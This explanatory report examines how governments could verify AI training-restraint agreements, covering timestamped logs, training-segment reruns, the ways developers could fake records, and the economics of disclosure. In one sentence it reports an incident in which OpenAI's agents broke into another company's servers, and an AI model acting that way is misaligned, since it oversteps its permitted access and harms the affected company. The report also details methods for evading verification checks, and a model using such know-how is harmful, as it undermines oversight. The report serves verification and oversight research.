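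Publishing could also help people misuse AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful models with downloadable weights, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), which adds that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Total research transparency avoids this danger by keeping weights secret, whereas Marin and Ai2 publish theirs. But it also lets the public experiment on half-trained models, which may not have learned to refuse dangerous requests. Instructions for making a weapon would easily fit through the outgoing channel, and the system would then copy them into a free public database. To prevent this, someone would have to screen the output, and that person could also hold back material for worse reasons.

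Detailed public records could also help rivals, hackers and foreign adversaries find security weaknesses, even if the weights stayed secret. AI Frontiers argues for more oversight of companies' internal systems, but also for protecting them from all three groups.

Full openness could also make a record less informative. The AI Futures Project worries that companies would avoid research that might make them look bad, such as tests of whether their models misbehave, if they couldn't keep the results private. A public record with few bad results might then mean either that the models behaved well or that companies had done little testing. Companies might do more of this research if only auditors and a few other companies saw the results, as under filtered transparency.

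A company could avoid some of these drawbacks if the agreement only limits compute. The estimate for Marin's run needed only the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, which a company could publish without revealing how it trained the model. But outsiders checking compliance with a ban on certain kinds of research would need to see the company's methods, which are among the things it most wants to keep secret.

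## What a dated public record can prove

A government that relies on a developer's record needs to know that nobody has rewritten it since the developer published it. Inventors had a similar problem long before computers, because they sometimes had to prove when they had an idea. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes one accepted solution, a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages. The inventor writes in it every day and leaves no page blank, and a notary stamps it from time to time. Anyone who tears out a page or squeezes in an entry is likely to leave traces. Changes to a digital file leave no such physical traces, so Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to date the data itself.

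### Fixing a file in time

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone can compute a file's hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Changing a single digit in a training log produces a completely different string.

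A developer can commit itself to a file without showing it by publishing the file's hash, a method called a hash commitment. Suppose a company completes a training log on 3 March and publishes its 64-character hash the same day. In September it gives the log to an inspector, who computes the hash again. If the hashes match, the inspector has exactly the log that the company held on 3 March. The contents stay secret in the meantime, although the company should add random characters to a short or predictable file before hashing it, since outsiders could otherwise guess the contents and test each guess.

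The inspector also needs a reason to believe the date. The company could send its hash to a timestamping service, which would add the time and sign the result with a secret key. But someone could bribe or pressure the service into signing a false date, and a rival government would worry about that if the service were in the company's country.

Haber and Stornetta proposed chaining the timestamps together, so that each certificate includes information from the one before it. To back-date a file to 3 March, the service would have to insert it among certificates that other customers already hold, and theirs would no longer fit. The service can't post-date a file either, because next week's certificate has to include parts of requests that nobody has made yet. The only remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of fake customers longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

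They also designed a version with no central service. The file's hash selects a group of other users, effectively at random, and each of them has to date and sign the file. A cheat would have to keep altering the file until its hash selected only accomplices. If half of all users were corrupt and each file needed 80 witnesses, this would take about 2⁸⁰ (10²⁴) attempts. Rival governments might like this version because neither would have to trust the other's timestamping service.

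### Logs that can only grow

A large developer would have far too many files to publish every hash. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, solved this by arranging the hashes in a tree. A computer joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any file would change the root, so publishing the root commits the developer to all of them. To prove later that one file was in the tree, its owner needs only the hashes that the computer combined with it on the way to the root. For a million files, that means 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing each day's root in a newspaper, because libraries in many places would keep copies.

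Certificate Transparency uses the same kind of tree to monitor website certificates, the files a browser uses to check a website's identity. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies public logs where anyone can submit a certificate and nobody can remove one unnoticed. Each log's operator regularly signs and publishes the current root. Anyone who kept an earlier root can ask for a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the current log still contains everything the earlier one did. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes.

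A developer could keep its training record in a log like this, adding an entry when each run starts and whenever it saves a copy of the model. Outsiders could then tell if an entry changed or disappeared. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype in which a separate system writes the record instead of the developer. The developer submits its data, model and settings to that system, which trains the model and then hashes and signs the record. So far the prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, which is far from frontier AI.

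A log's operator could still cheat by showing different versions to different readers. Laurie and colleagues leave this problem to other work and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. Readers can protect themselves by comparing the roots they received. Publishing the root in a newspaper makes this easy, since everyone can look up the same 64 characters.

A record that supports a long agreement may also outlast the cryptography that protects it. Haber and Stornetta point out that breaking a hash function would cast doubt on every earlier timestamp made with it. The remedy is to timestamp again with a better method before the old one fails. Haber and Stornetta first thought it would be enough to renew the certificate, but Bayer and colleagues noted that someone who could make two files with the same hash could still swap the file. The owner therefore has to timestamp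 the file and its certificate together.

The problem became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell which signed timestamps are at risk, but they said the newer US "post-quantum" standards are unaffected. One of those standards builds signatures out of ordinary hash functions, which suggests that the common hash functions are still sound. If only signatures are weak, chained timestamps should be more reliable than signed dates alone, because chaining fixes the order of events without relying on signatures. A developer that wants its 2026 records to count in 2036 should still renew them early.

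### What the date establishes

A valid timestamp shows that a file existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since.

A dated record is useful against cover-ups planned after the fact. Haber and Stornetta imagine a company that handles large numbers of documents, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company timestamped every document on the day it was handled, it can't alter those few once it learns which ones matter. Similarly, an AI company that logs all its runs automatically can't rewrite its March entries after a dispute breaks out in June. But a company that plans to break a restraint agreement knows which run it wants to hide before the run begins, so it can write a false entry at the time or make none.

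The date does not show whether the file was true. If an engineer records only a tenth of the computation a run used, the false figure still gets a valid timestamp.

The file may also not be the only version. A company that is unsure how much computation it will later want to admit to could commit to two records of the same run, one giving 9 × 10²³ operations and the other 2 × 10²⁴, and later reveal whichever suits it. If every developer had to make its commitments in a single named log, inspectors could count them and ask to see the file behind each one. They would still have to find any commitments the company had made through a subsidiary.

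The log also cannot show that nothing was left out. The numbering or the hashes will reveal that an entry was deleted, but not that something was never recorded.

Certificate Transparency gets round this problem in a way that AI developers can't simply copy. Laurie and colleagues intend that browsers will eventually reject any certificate that isn't in a log, which would make an unlogged certificate almost useless. Website owners also have a reason to watch the logs for certificates that someone else has obtained in their name. But a secretly trained model works just as well without a log entry, and its owner doesn't have to show it to anyone.

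The nearest equivalent would be a rule that data centres could run a model on a large scale only if it had a declared training history. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes this among the checks inspectors could use. The rule would make a hidden model hard to sell to millions of customers, but it would do much less about a model that a company used only for its own research, or that an army ran in a building the inspectors didn't know about.

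### Testing a record against the model it describes

Timestamps can't show that an entry is false, but a checker can partly test a training record against the resulting model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using such tests to verify international rules on AI. (Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind.) A model's starting weights, its training data in order, and the training settings almost entirely determine its final weights. Shavit's term "training transcript" covers the data, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

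Rerunning the whole training would cost as much as the original, so the checker reruns only parts of it:

1. The developer saves checkpoints during training and commits to the full transcript with a hash.
2. The checker then picks some segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
3. For each segment, the checker loads the first checkpoint and trains it on the data that the developer declared.
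4. The checker compares the result with the next checkpoint in the transcript.

The first two steps must come in that order, because a developer that knew which segments the checker would pick could record those accurately and invent the rest.

Honest results won't match exactly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran honest training on ten types of chip to measure how far the results normally differ. Their checker rejects a segment only if it falls outside that range. It caught every attempt at four common kinds of cheating, including skipping some of the data and using less precise arithmetic. They also tested an attacker that knew the permitted range and stayed inside it, but it never changed the model's behaviour as intended. The same attack succeeded against each of three older methods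 in at least one setting.

Su and colleagues report that their system added 14.3 per cent to the computation when they further trained Qwen3, a language model. But they designed it for customers who specify a training job and pay a contractor to do it. A contractor that cheats loses its deposit. Under a restraint agreement, the developer would both write the specification and do the training, and it might willingly lose a deposit to gain a decisive military advantage.

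### Fake histories

Even if every segment passes, the transcript may not be the model's real history. A developer could train a model in secret and then present the finished weights as the random starting point of a new run. It could also split one long run into several short ones, presenting the final weights of each as the random starting point of the next. A run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations would then look like four runs below the 10²⁴ limit in MIRI's draft. To prevent this, Shavit would require developers to generate their starting weights from a public formula and a short number, or seed, so that a checker can regenerate them.

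*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calculates the random seed from hashes of the training data. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, so altering even one item changes both. A developer would therefore find it very hard to craft fake data that leads to a model it already has, because it can't know what state the model will be in when each item is used.

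They also found a way to test whether a model trained on the declared data. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, but this advantage fades. If a developer reports training on certain documents between the ninth and tenth checkpoints, the model's advantage on those documents should jump at the tenth. A checker can look for this jump in every segment of training by testing 1 per cent of the data, which takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training.

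Choi and colleagues tried out several deceptions on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters.

| Deception | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining the records of two runs, to hide the early data of the later one | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the data before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints to smooth over the jump | No sign that the model had just seen the declared data |
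| Declaring data that the model never saw | Weaker signs of memory than in an honest segment |
| Training on extra data without declaring it | An unusually large change in the weights, which a rerun could confirm |

The memory test can't detect extra data, because the checker doesn't know what to test for. Choi and colleagues say that a developer could add a modest amount in a few segments undetected. Their seed also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where a model produces much of its data during training, because nobody can hash data that doesn't exist yet. This is a serious gap for restraint agreements, since MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training. Choi and colleagues describe the whole set of tests as an opening proposal and offer no proof that it can withstand new attacks.

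Baker and colleagues have since described some ways a developer could cheat. It could submit "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to follow the standard structure of a training program, so that each update has to come from a calculation on the data. A developer could also invent work to explain chip time it had used for a secret run. It might claim to have done the same job more often than it did, or submit code full of pointless calculations that it never carried out. They think the pointless calculations would be the hardest of these to catch.

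Seeds can also help prove that a run began after a certain date, which a timestamp can't do. Bayer and colleagues give the general rule that the file has to contain something nobody could have predicted before that date. Inspectors could draw a random number in public on 1 January and require every new run to include it in its seed. A run that passed the checks would have to have started after the draw. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar, in which a run's results depend on a value that the inspectors supply. Neither method would rule out an earlier run that the developer kept out of the record.

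### Who could do the checking

A checker needs the weights, data and code to rerun a segment of training. Marin and Ai2 publish all of these. Total research transparency would keep the weights and much of the data secret, so the public couldn't rerun it independently.

Shavit proposes that developers publish only hashes of their transcripts, then bring the files to be checked on a group of computers that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". The more recent *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* does not need them. Each side would recompute the work on machines it trusts, and the two would compare results under rules that protect confidential information. The design also includes devices that monitor the data centre's network, much like those Cankaya and colleagues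 propose.

### How many segments to check

If a fraction *f* of the segments in a record are false and a checker tests *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a fraction *f* of segments are false, each random check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on a true one, so the chance that *n* checks all land on true segments is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1 per cent of segments are false, 100 checks have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment, and 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance.

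| Share of segments that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0% (the forbidden run isn't in the record) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row matters most for a restraint agreement, because no number of checks will find a run that isn't in the record. Shavit encourages companies to publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, but says this wouldn't prove they hadn't trained other models as well.

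The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false segment. If it detects only half of them, the chance of finding at least one with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and the checker needs about 600 checks to restore it to 95. Random checks are especially poor at finding a single false join between two real runs. If only one segment in a record of 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 3 per cent chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest adding tests that take little compute and cover every segment, such as looking for jumps in the weights. Choi and colleagues use similar tests to decide which segments to rerun.

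The computation needed for checking depends on how many segments the checkpoints divide the run into. With 1,000 equal segments, rerunning 300 would use 30 per cent as much computation as the original training. With 10,000 segments, rerunning 300 would use only 3 per cent, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model with a trillion parameters, the weights in each checkpoint take up 2 terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints would need about 20,000 terabytes for the weights alone.

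More checks also mean more false alarms. When Su and colleagues reused their permitted range with different data, chips and settings, it wrongly rejected an average of 0.055 per cent of honest segments. At that rate, an honest developer would have about a 15 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 independent checks. A failed check should therefore lead to a second rerun, preferably on other chips, before anyone accuses the developer of cheating.

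### How much a clean record should change a reader's mind

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a foreign developer is cheating. The developer then produces a clean record, meaning one that passes every check. How far the government's suspicion should fall depends on how often cheats would produce a clean record too.

Suppose, for illustration, that a compliant developer shows a clean record 95 per cent of the time, because honest companies sometimes lose files or trigger false alarms. Suppose also that a cheat shows one 80 per cent of the time, as would happen if four in five cheats left the forbidden run out of the log and the rest logged it under a false description and got caught. Even perfect checking of the entries couldn't lower the 80 per cent.

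Now imagine 1,000 such developers, of which 200 are cheating. The clean records come from 160 cheats and 760 compliant developers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a developer with a clean record is cheating:

160 ÷ (160 + 760) = 17 per cent

All the publishing, timestamping and checking has reduced the government's suspicion by less than three percentage points.

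Suppose the government also gets an independent account of what the developer's chips were doing, and this cuts a cheat's chance of appearing clean to 10 per cent. Only 20 of the 200 cheats now appear clean, and the suspicion falls to 20 ÷ (20 + 760), or about 2.6 per cent. The result hardly changes if errors in the chip account make more honest developers look bad. If only 85 per cent of honest developers appeared clean, the suspicion would be 2.9 per cent.

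| Suspicion beforehand | After a clean record | After a clean record and a clean chip account |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 17% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 46% | 10% |

A record that fails its checks is much more informative than one that passes. In the example, 40 of the 200 cheats and 40 of the 800 compliant developers would fail, so a failure would raise the probability that a developer is cheating from 20 to 50 per cent. That would justify an investigation, though half of the developers investigated would be compliant.

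A government may learn little more from a clean year of monthly records than from a clean month, because the records are not independent. A developer that has found a way to keep a secret project out of its January record can use the same method in February. If the twelve records were independent, a clean year would lower the government's suspicion from 20 per cent to about 3.

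## How to judge what has been left out

Checking cannot find a training run that a developer never recorded, so a reader also has to decide what to infer from the developer's silence. Economists have for decades studied a similar problem, in which a company knows something about its prospects that investors don't and can choose whether to publish the evidence. They ask when investors can safely assume that a company with good news would have published it.

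### Why companies might publish everything

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under ideal conditions, a company gains nothing by keeping quiet. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument with students' grade averages, spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that at first only students with 3.8 or more reveal their averages. The rest have between 2.0 and 3.8, so people assume that a silent student has about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would then look better by revealing their average. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until the only silent student is the one with the lowest average, who has nothing to gain by speaking.

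If people assumed the worst of any AI developer that published nothing, every developer with something better to show would publish, and governments would hardly need to demand records.

But unravelling happens only if the published evidence is true, publishing it has no drawbacks for the developer, and everyone knows that the evidence exists. Reruns and hash commitments can help with the first condition, but the other two are doubtful for AI. The audience also has to penalise silence. Investors can easily do this by paying less for shares, but a government may be reluctant to accuse a rival state of cheating just because one of its companies has published less than usual.

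### When publishing is costly

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of publishing to the model in 1983. Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing costs each company *c*. Companies below some threshold *T* stay silent, and investors value them at their average, *T*/2. A company at the threshold gets the same from publishing as from silence, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the worst fifth of companies silent, and a cost of 0.5 or more silences all of them.

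Publication can harm AI developers in similar ways when it would give away trade secrets or expose weaknesses in their security. Companies in other industries hold back information for similar reasons, even under pressure to disclose it. Smith cites studies that found that firms often redact the contracts they have to file with US regulators, and that managers sometimes refuse to answer investors' questions about amounts of money, locations and times. Amounts, locations and times are also much of what a foreign government would want to know about training runs.

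A fixed cost is a simplification, because a developer loses more by revealing an excellent method than a mediocre one. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which others act against a company that reports very good news, so the company may publish only moderate results. An AI developer might likewise keep quiet about a breakthrough as well as about a breach. The breakthrough could itself be a breach if it came from research that the restraint agreement prohibits.

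### When nobody knows whether the evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information that would cost their firms nothing to release. He argued that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has any information, so managers with bad news can hide among those who have no news.

To apply this to AI, suppose a developer's quality is a number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, that measures how good its compliance would look if outsiders could see everything. The developer holds publishable evidence of its quality with probability *q*. Outsiders know *q*, but they don't know whether a particular silent developer holds evidence. A developer that has evidence publishes it only if doing so makes it look better than silence would, so it withholds evidence of quality below some threshold *t*.

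The silent developers are of two kinds. A fraction 1 − *q* of all developers have no evidence, and their average quality is ½. A fraction *qt* have evidence but withhold it, and their average quality is *t*/2. Outsiders therefore estimate a silent developer's quality as

[(1 − *q*) × ½ + *qt* × *t*/2] ÷ [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]

A developer exactly at the threshold looks equally good either way, so this estimate must equal *t*. Rearranging gives *qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the solution is

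*t* = *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *q*

The same algebra shows that a fraction *s* of all developers stay silent and a fraction 1 − *s* of the silent ones are hiding something.

| Chance that a developer holds evidence (*q*) | It withholds anything below (*t*) | Developers who stay silent | Silent developers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
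| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

When *q* is 0.5, outsiders rate a silent developer at 0.41, not far below the average of 0.5, and most silent developers have no evidence to publish. When *q* is 0.99, outsiders rate a silent developer at 0.09 and are right to suspect it of withholding evidence. Developers publish more as outsiders become surer that the evidence exists.

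However, developers always withhold the worst evidence. If breaches of an agreement made up the worst 5 per cent of cases, *q* would have to be above 99.7 per cent before developers volunteered evidence of even the mildest breach. Some evidence will stay hidden as long as *q* is below 1. If every developer with evidence published it, outsiders would assume that silent developers had none and rate them at 0.5, so a developer whose evidence would earn a lower rating would do better to withhold it.

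Smith notes that managers of real companies publish bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps because they want a reputation for honesty or fear lawsuits if they delay. AI companies may do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 contained some alarming information that the company didn't have to disclose. This moderately improved his view of the company, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That presumption calls for caution, because in Dye's model a developer that withholds everything below 0.24 still publishes plenty of news that is worse than average.

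### How publishing by default could help

If a developer normally releases a log for every training run and explains each exception, outsiders will expect a log for any run they know about and notice if it is missing. They can then be nearly certain that the evidence exists, so *q* is close to 1 for that run. Routine publication may also take less work than preparing a special report.

Publishing by default makes a gap noticeable only if outsiders know what should be there. It doesn't help with a run that nobody outside the developer knows about, because the published logs look the same as if that run had never happened.

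A developer can also hide a forbidden run among legitimate exceptions. The run could easily go unnoticed if the developer withholds a third of its logs for "security reasons", but less easily if it withholds one in a thousand, because people would then be likely to question each exception.

Outsiders can sometimes find gaps in a company's record by comparing it with a list of what it should cover. They know which models the company has released to the public. Some companies' safety policies also give timelines for testing models, for instance during training and before and after release, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so a reader can count the tests that are due and see whether the company has reported them. These comparisons would not reveal a secret training run, because neither list would include it.

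### What AI companies choose to omit

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* and concludes that a long report can still be incomplete. The admission supported Amodei's argument for embedded evaluators, but it still carries some weight because it weakens the assurance that Anthropic's own reports can give.

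METR's experience shows how much a company can control even when it lets an outsider ask the questions. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot study with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI systems inside companies would act against their developers' intentions. Cotra, who helped to run the study, describes the process in her blog Planned Obsolescence. METR sent the companies a questionnaire in which every question had to be obviously relevant to that risk, so it couldn't make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies could then redact what METR published, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the material.

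A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking the owner "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" The owner could answer truthfully and the inspector could still miss a door. The questionnaire did produce some specific statements. For example, all four companies denied using model designs that reason in a form humans can't read, but METR had to think of that possibility before it could ask about it.

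The pilot's rules also made some omissions hard to notice. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could leave without public notice before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company joined and then left because it disliked the direction of the questions. This resembles Dye's model, where outsiders don't know whether a silent company has anything to report.

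METR mentioned redactions in the report only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it describes as subjective. It also stated that it knew of no other redacted information that was important to its conclusions. This is better than an unexplained redaction, because someone outside the company had seen the redacted material. But the statement doesn't cover material that the companies never showed METR. METR says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability, though the arrangement improved on earlier ones in which it had to submit some reports to companies for approval.

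### A list that the companies didn't write

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on a standard list of 100 things they could disclose, so outsiders can see omissions even if the company would rather not draw attention to them. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the previous edition.

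Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Even so, the average is too low to assume that companies disclose most of what matters. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) reports that leading developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, increasingly withhold the size of their datasets, their models' parameter counts and the cost of computation. Without figures like these, outsiders can't make the simple estimate of training compute that Marin's record allowed.

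The index also depends on who supplies the information. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their flagship models, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and the two newly scored Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The scores cover one model per company, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. A company could score 100 and still have an unreported model, because the index measures how much it discloses about a publicly known model.

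Some disclosure is also moving out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on sharing information privately. A private report to the US or Chinese government may help that country's regulators, but the other government can't check it.

### Whether companies kept earlier promises

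In 2023, leading AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes two cases from 2025 that tested this promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

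The promise's wording left room for argument. It didn't require a company to publish its report on the day of the release, and a company can dispute whether a model is "significant". Even so, for weeks outsiders didn't know whether Google had tested its model for dangerous abilities. These two cases show that a company may let a voluntary deadline slip or skip a report when no law compels it to publish, though they can't establish how often companies break their promises.

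Outsiders noticed both gaps because the models were being sold. They knew that a report should exist, or at least that the company had promised one. If Google had trained the model only for its own researchers, the promise wouldn't have applied, and no outsider would have expected a report.

Vague promises are harder still to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about safety are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Elsewhere she gives the example of many companies saying they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning. A reader who doesn't know how much pressure is too much can't tell whether a company has failed to report a breach. Still, several companies have reported that they trained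 on this reasoning by accident, so companies sometimes volunteer bad news even without a precise rule.

Cotra therefore wants investigators to gather and publish much more evidence, instead of just checking what companies claim. Her own organisation, METR, also left things out of its report on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. The report explained METR's methods but did not include the prompts and code that METR used in its analysis.

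### Employees who know what is missing

Employees may know about a training run or a failed test that their company has left out of its disclosures. If they are willing to tell outsiders, they provide one of the few checks on completeness that don't depend on what the company reports.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how fragile this check can be. On 9 October, the company confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

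The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the letter he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

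A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, and few would let evaluators in if employees could ignore the rules. But the public hasn't seen the messages or the investigation's findings, so it can't judge whether the three broke a reasonable rule or OpenAI applied one selectively.

The dismissals could affect what employees disclose, whichever side is right. The researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the case would discourage open disagreement on safety. If employees are unsure what they may tell an evaluator, some will say less. A foreign government should then be less reassured that nobody has reported a hidden run. It would want rules that specify in advance what employees may disclose and to whom, and a way to appeal to someone outside the company.

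### Signs of an omission

A reader can also look for signs of omission within the record itself. A company that cheats carefully could avoid all of them by numbering the entries without gaps and including a few harmless failures. These signs are more likely to expose carelessness, or a company that is gradually becoming less open.

Gaps in numbering are the easiest sign of an omission to spot. If a computer numbers each run when it starts, readers who see a record jump from run 411 to run 413 know to ask about run 412. But if staff number the entries only when they publish them, the sequence will look complete however many runs they leave out. Readers therefore need to know who assigns the numbers and when.

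An evaluator inside the company could go further by keeping her own list of runs. Suppose she notes 50 that she happens to come across and later finds all of them in the published record. If the developer had left out 6 per cent of its runs at random, she would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding all 50. But a developer that wants to hide a particular run will try to hide it from her too, so the test is better at detecting careless record-keeping than a secret project.

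A late entry may mean that the developer waited to see the result before deciding whether to publish. Timestamps can expose the delay if the company has to log each run at the start. Smith cites research showing that a company can benefit from waiting when other news is about to come out. Entries that appear only after a leak or a rival's question deserve close attention. A single late entry may just mean that someone was on holiday, but a pattern of bad results appearing months after good ones is harder to explain.

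Companies can also make omissions harder to see by changing what they report. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that AI companies often run different tests, and even when they use the same one they may choose different versions, tools or settings. A company can have a good reason to change tests, since a test stops being useful once most models get nearly full marks. A developer with nothing to hide could publish results in both the old and new formats for a while, so that readers can connect the two series. If a developer drops a measure just as the results start to worsen, readers should ask for the missing figures.

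Results that are always favourable are suspicious when the tests are hard enough to fail. If an honest developer gets an unfavourable result one time in ten, the chance of 40 favourable results in a row is only about 1.5 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. A developer with such a record may have hidden bad results or avoided tests that could embarrass it. Reporting how a model performs only with safeguards, or only without them, can also mask important risks, so *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends that developers report both.

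Comparing a developer's record with that of an open project makes missing failures easier to recognise. Most of the Snowball versions that Marin tracked never led to the released model, so a similar project that lists no abandoned versions has probably left out much of its work. Failed runs also use computing power, so a record of only successful runs can't account for all the computing power used.

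## When cheating would pay and whether it would be noticed

Checking a record for signs of omission mostly catches careless cheaters. A careful party would first work out whether breaking the agreement was worth the risk, and its rival can make the same calculation.

Cheating pays when the gain is larger than the chance of discovery in time multiplied by the loss that discovery would bring:

*G* > *p* × *L*

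The gain *G* is what a party gets from cheating beyond what it would get from keeping the agreement, such as a stronger model than its rival's. The loss *L* might be sanctions, the collapse of the agreement, or a rival that starts racing in earnest. Discovery is "in time" if it comes before the advantage is decisive, while the other side can still respond.

### A six-month secret run

A state might train a forbidden model in secret for six months and gain a decisive advantage only at the end. If others have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the run each month, their chance of discovering it within the six months is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. If the monthly chance is 30 per cent, the six-month chance is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 per cent.

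Under the rule above, cheating is worthwhile in the first case if the gain is more than about a quarter of the loss, and in the second only if the gain is nearly as large as the loss. But the rule assumes that the cheater keeps its gain after discovery. If the other side can cancel the gain, for example by catching up, the cheater benefits only if nobody finds out, and cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*. Moving from weak to strong detection then raises the gain needed to justify cheating by much more.

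| Monthly chance of discovery | Months in which discovery would be in time | Chance of discovery in time | Gain needed if the cheat keeps it | Gain needed if discovery cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 26% | 0.26 × loss | 0.36 × loss |
| 5% | 4 | 19% | 0.19 × loss | 0.23 × loss |
| 30% | 6 | 88% | 0.88 × loss | 7.5 × loss |
| 30% | 4 | 76% | 0.76 × loss | 3.2 × loss |

The rows with four months allow two months to organise a response. Two months may be optimistic, since the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after accusing Russia of breaking it.

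For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency's modelling aims for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). Over six months, the higher monthly rate gives nearly that chance of detection, and the lower one falls far short.

The example also assumes that every secret project is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of them have a 55 per cent chance of discovery each month and the other half only 5 per cent. The average is still 30 per cent, but the chance of discovering a randomly chosen project within six months falls from 88 to 63 per cent. Cheats also have some idea how easily a project would be found, and are less likely to start one that is easy to find.

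### How much time the other side has

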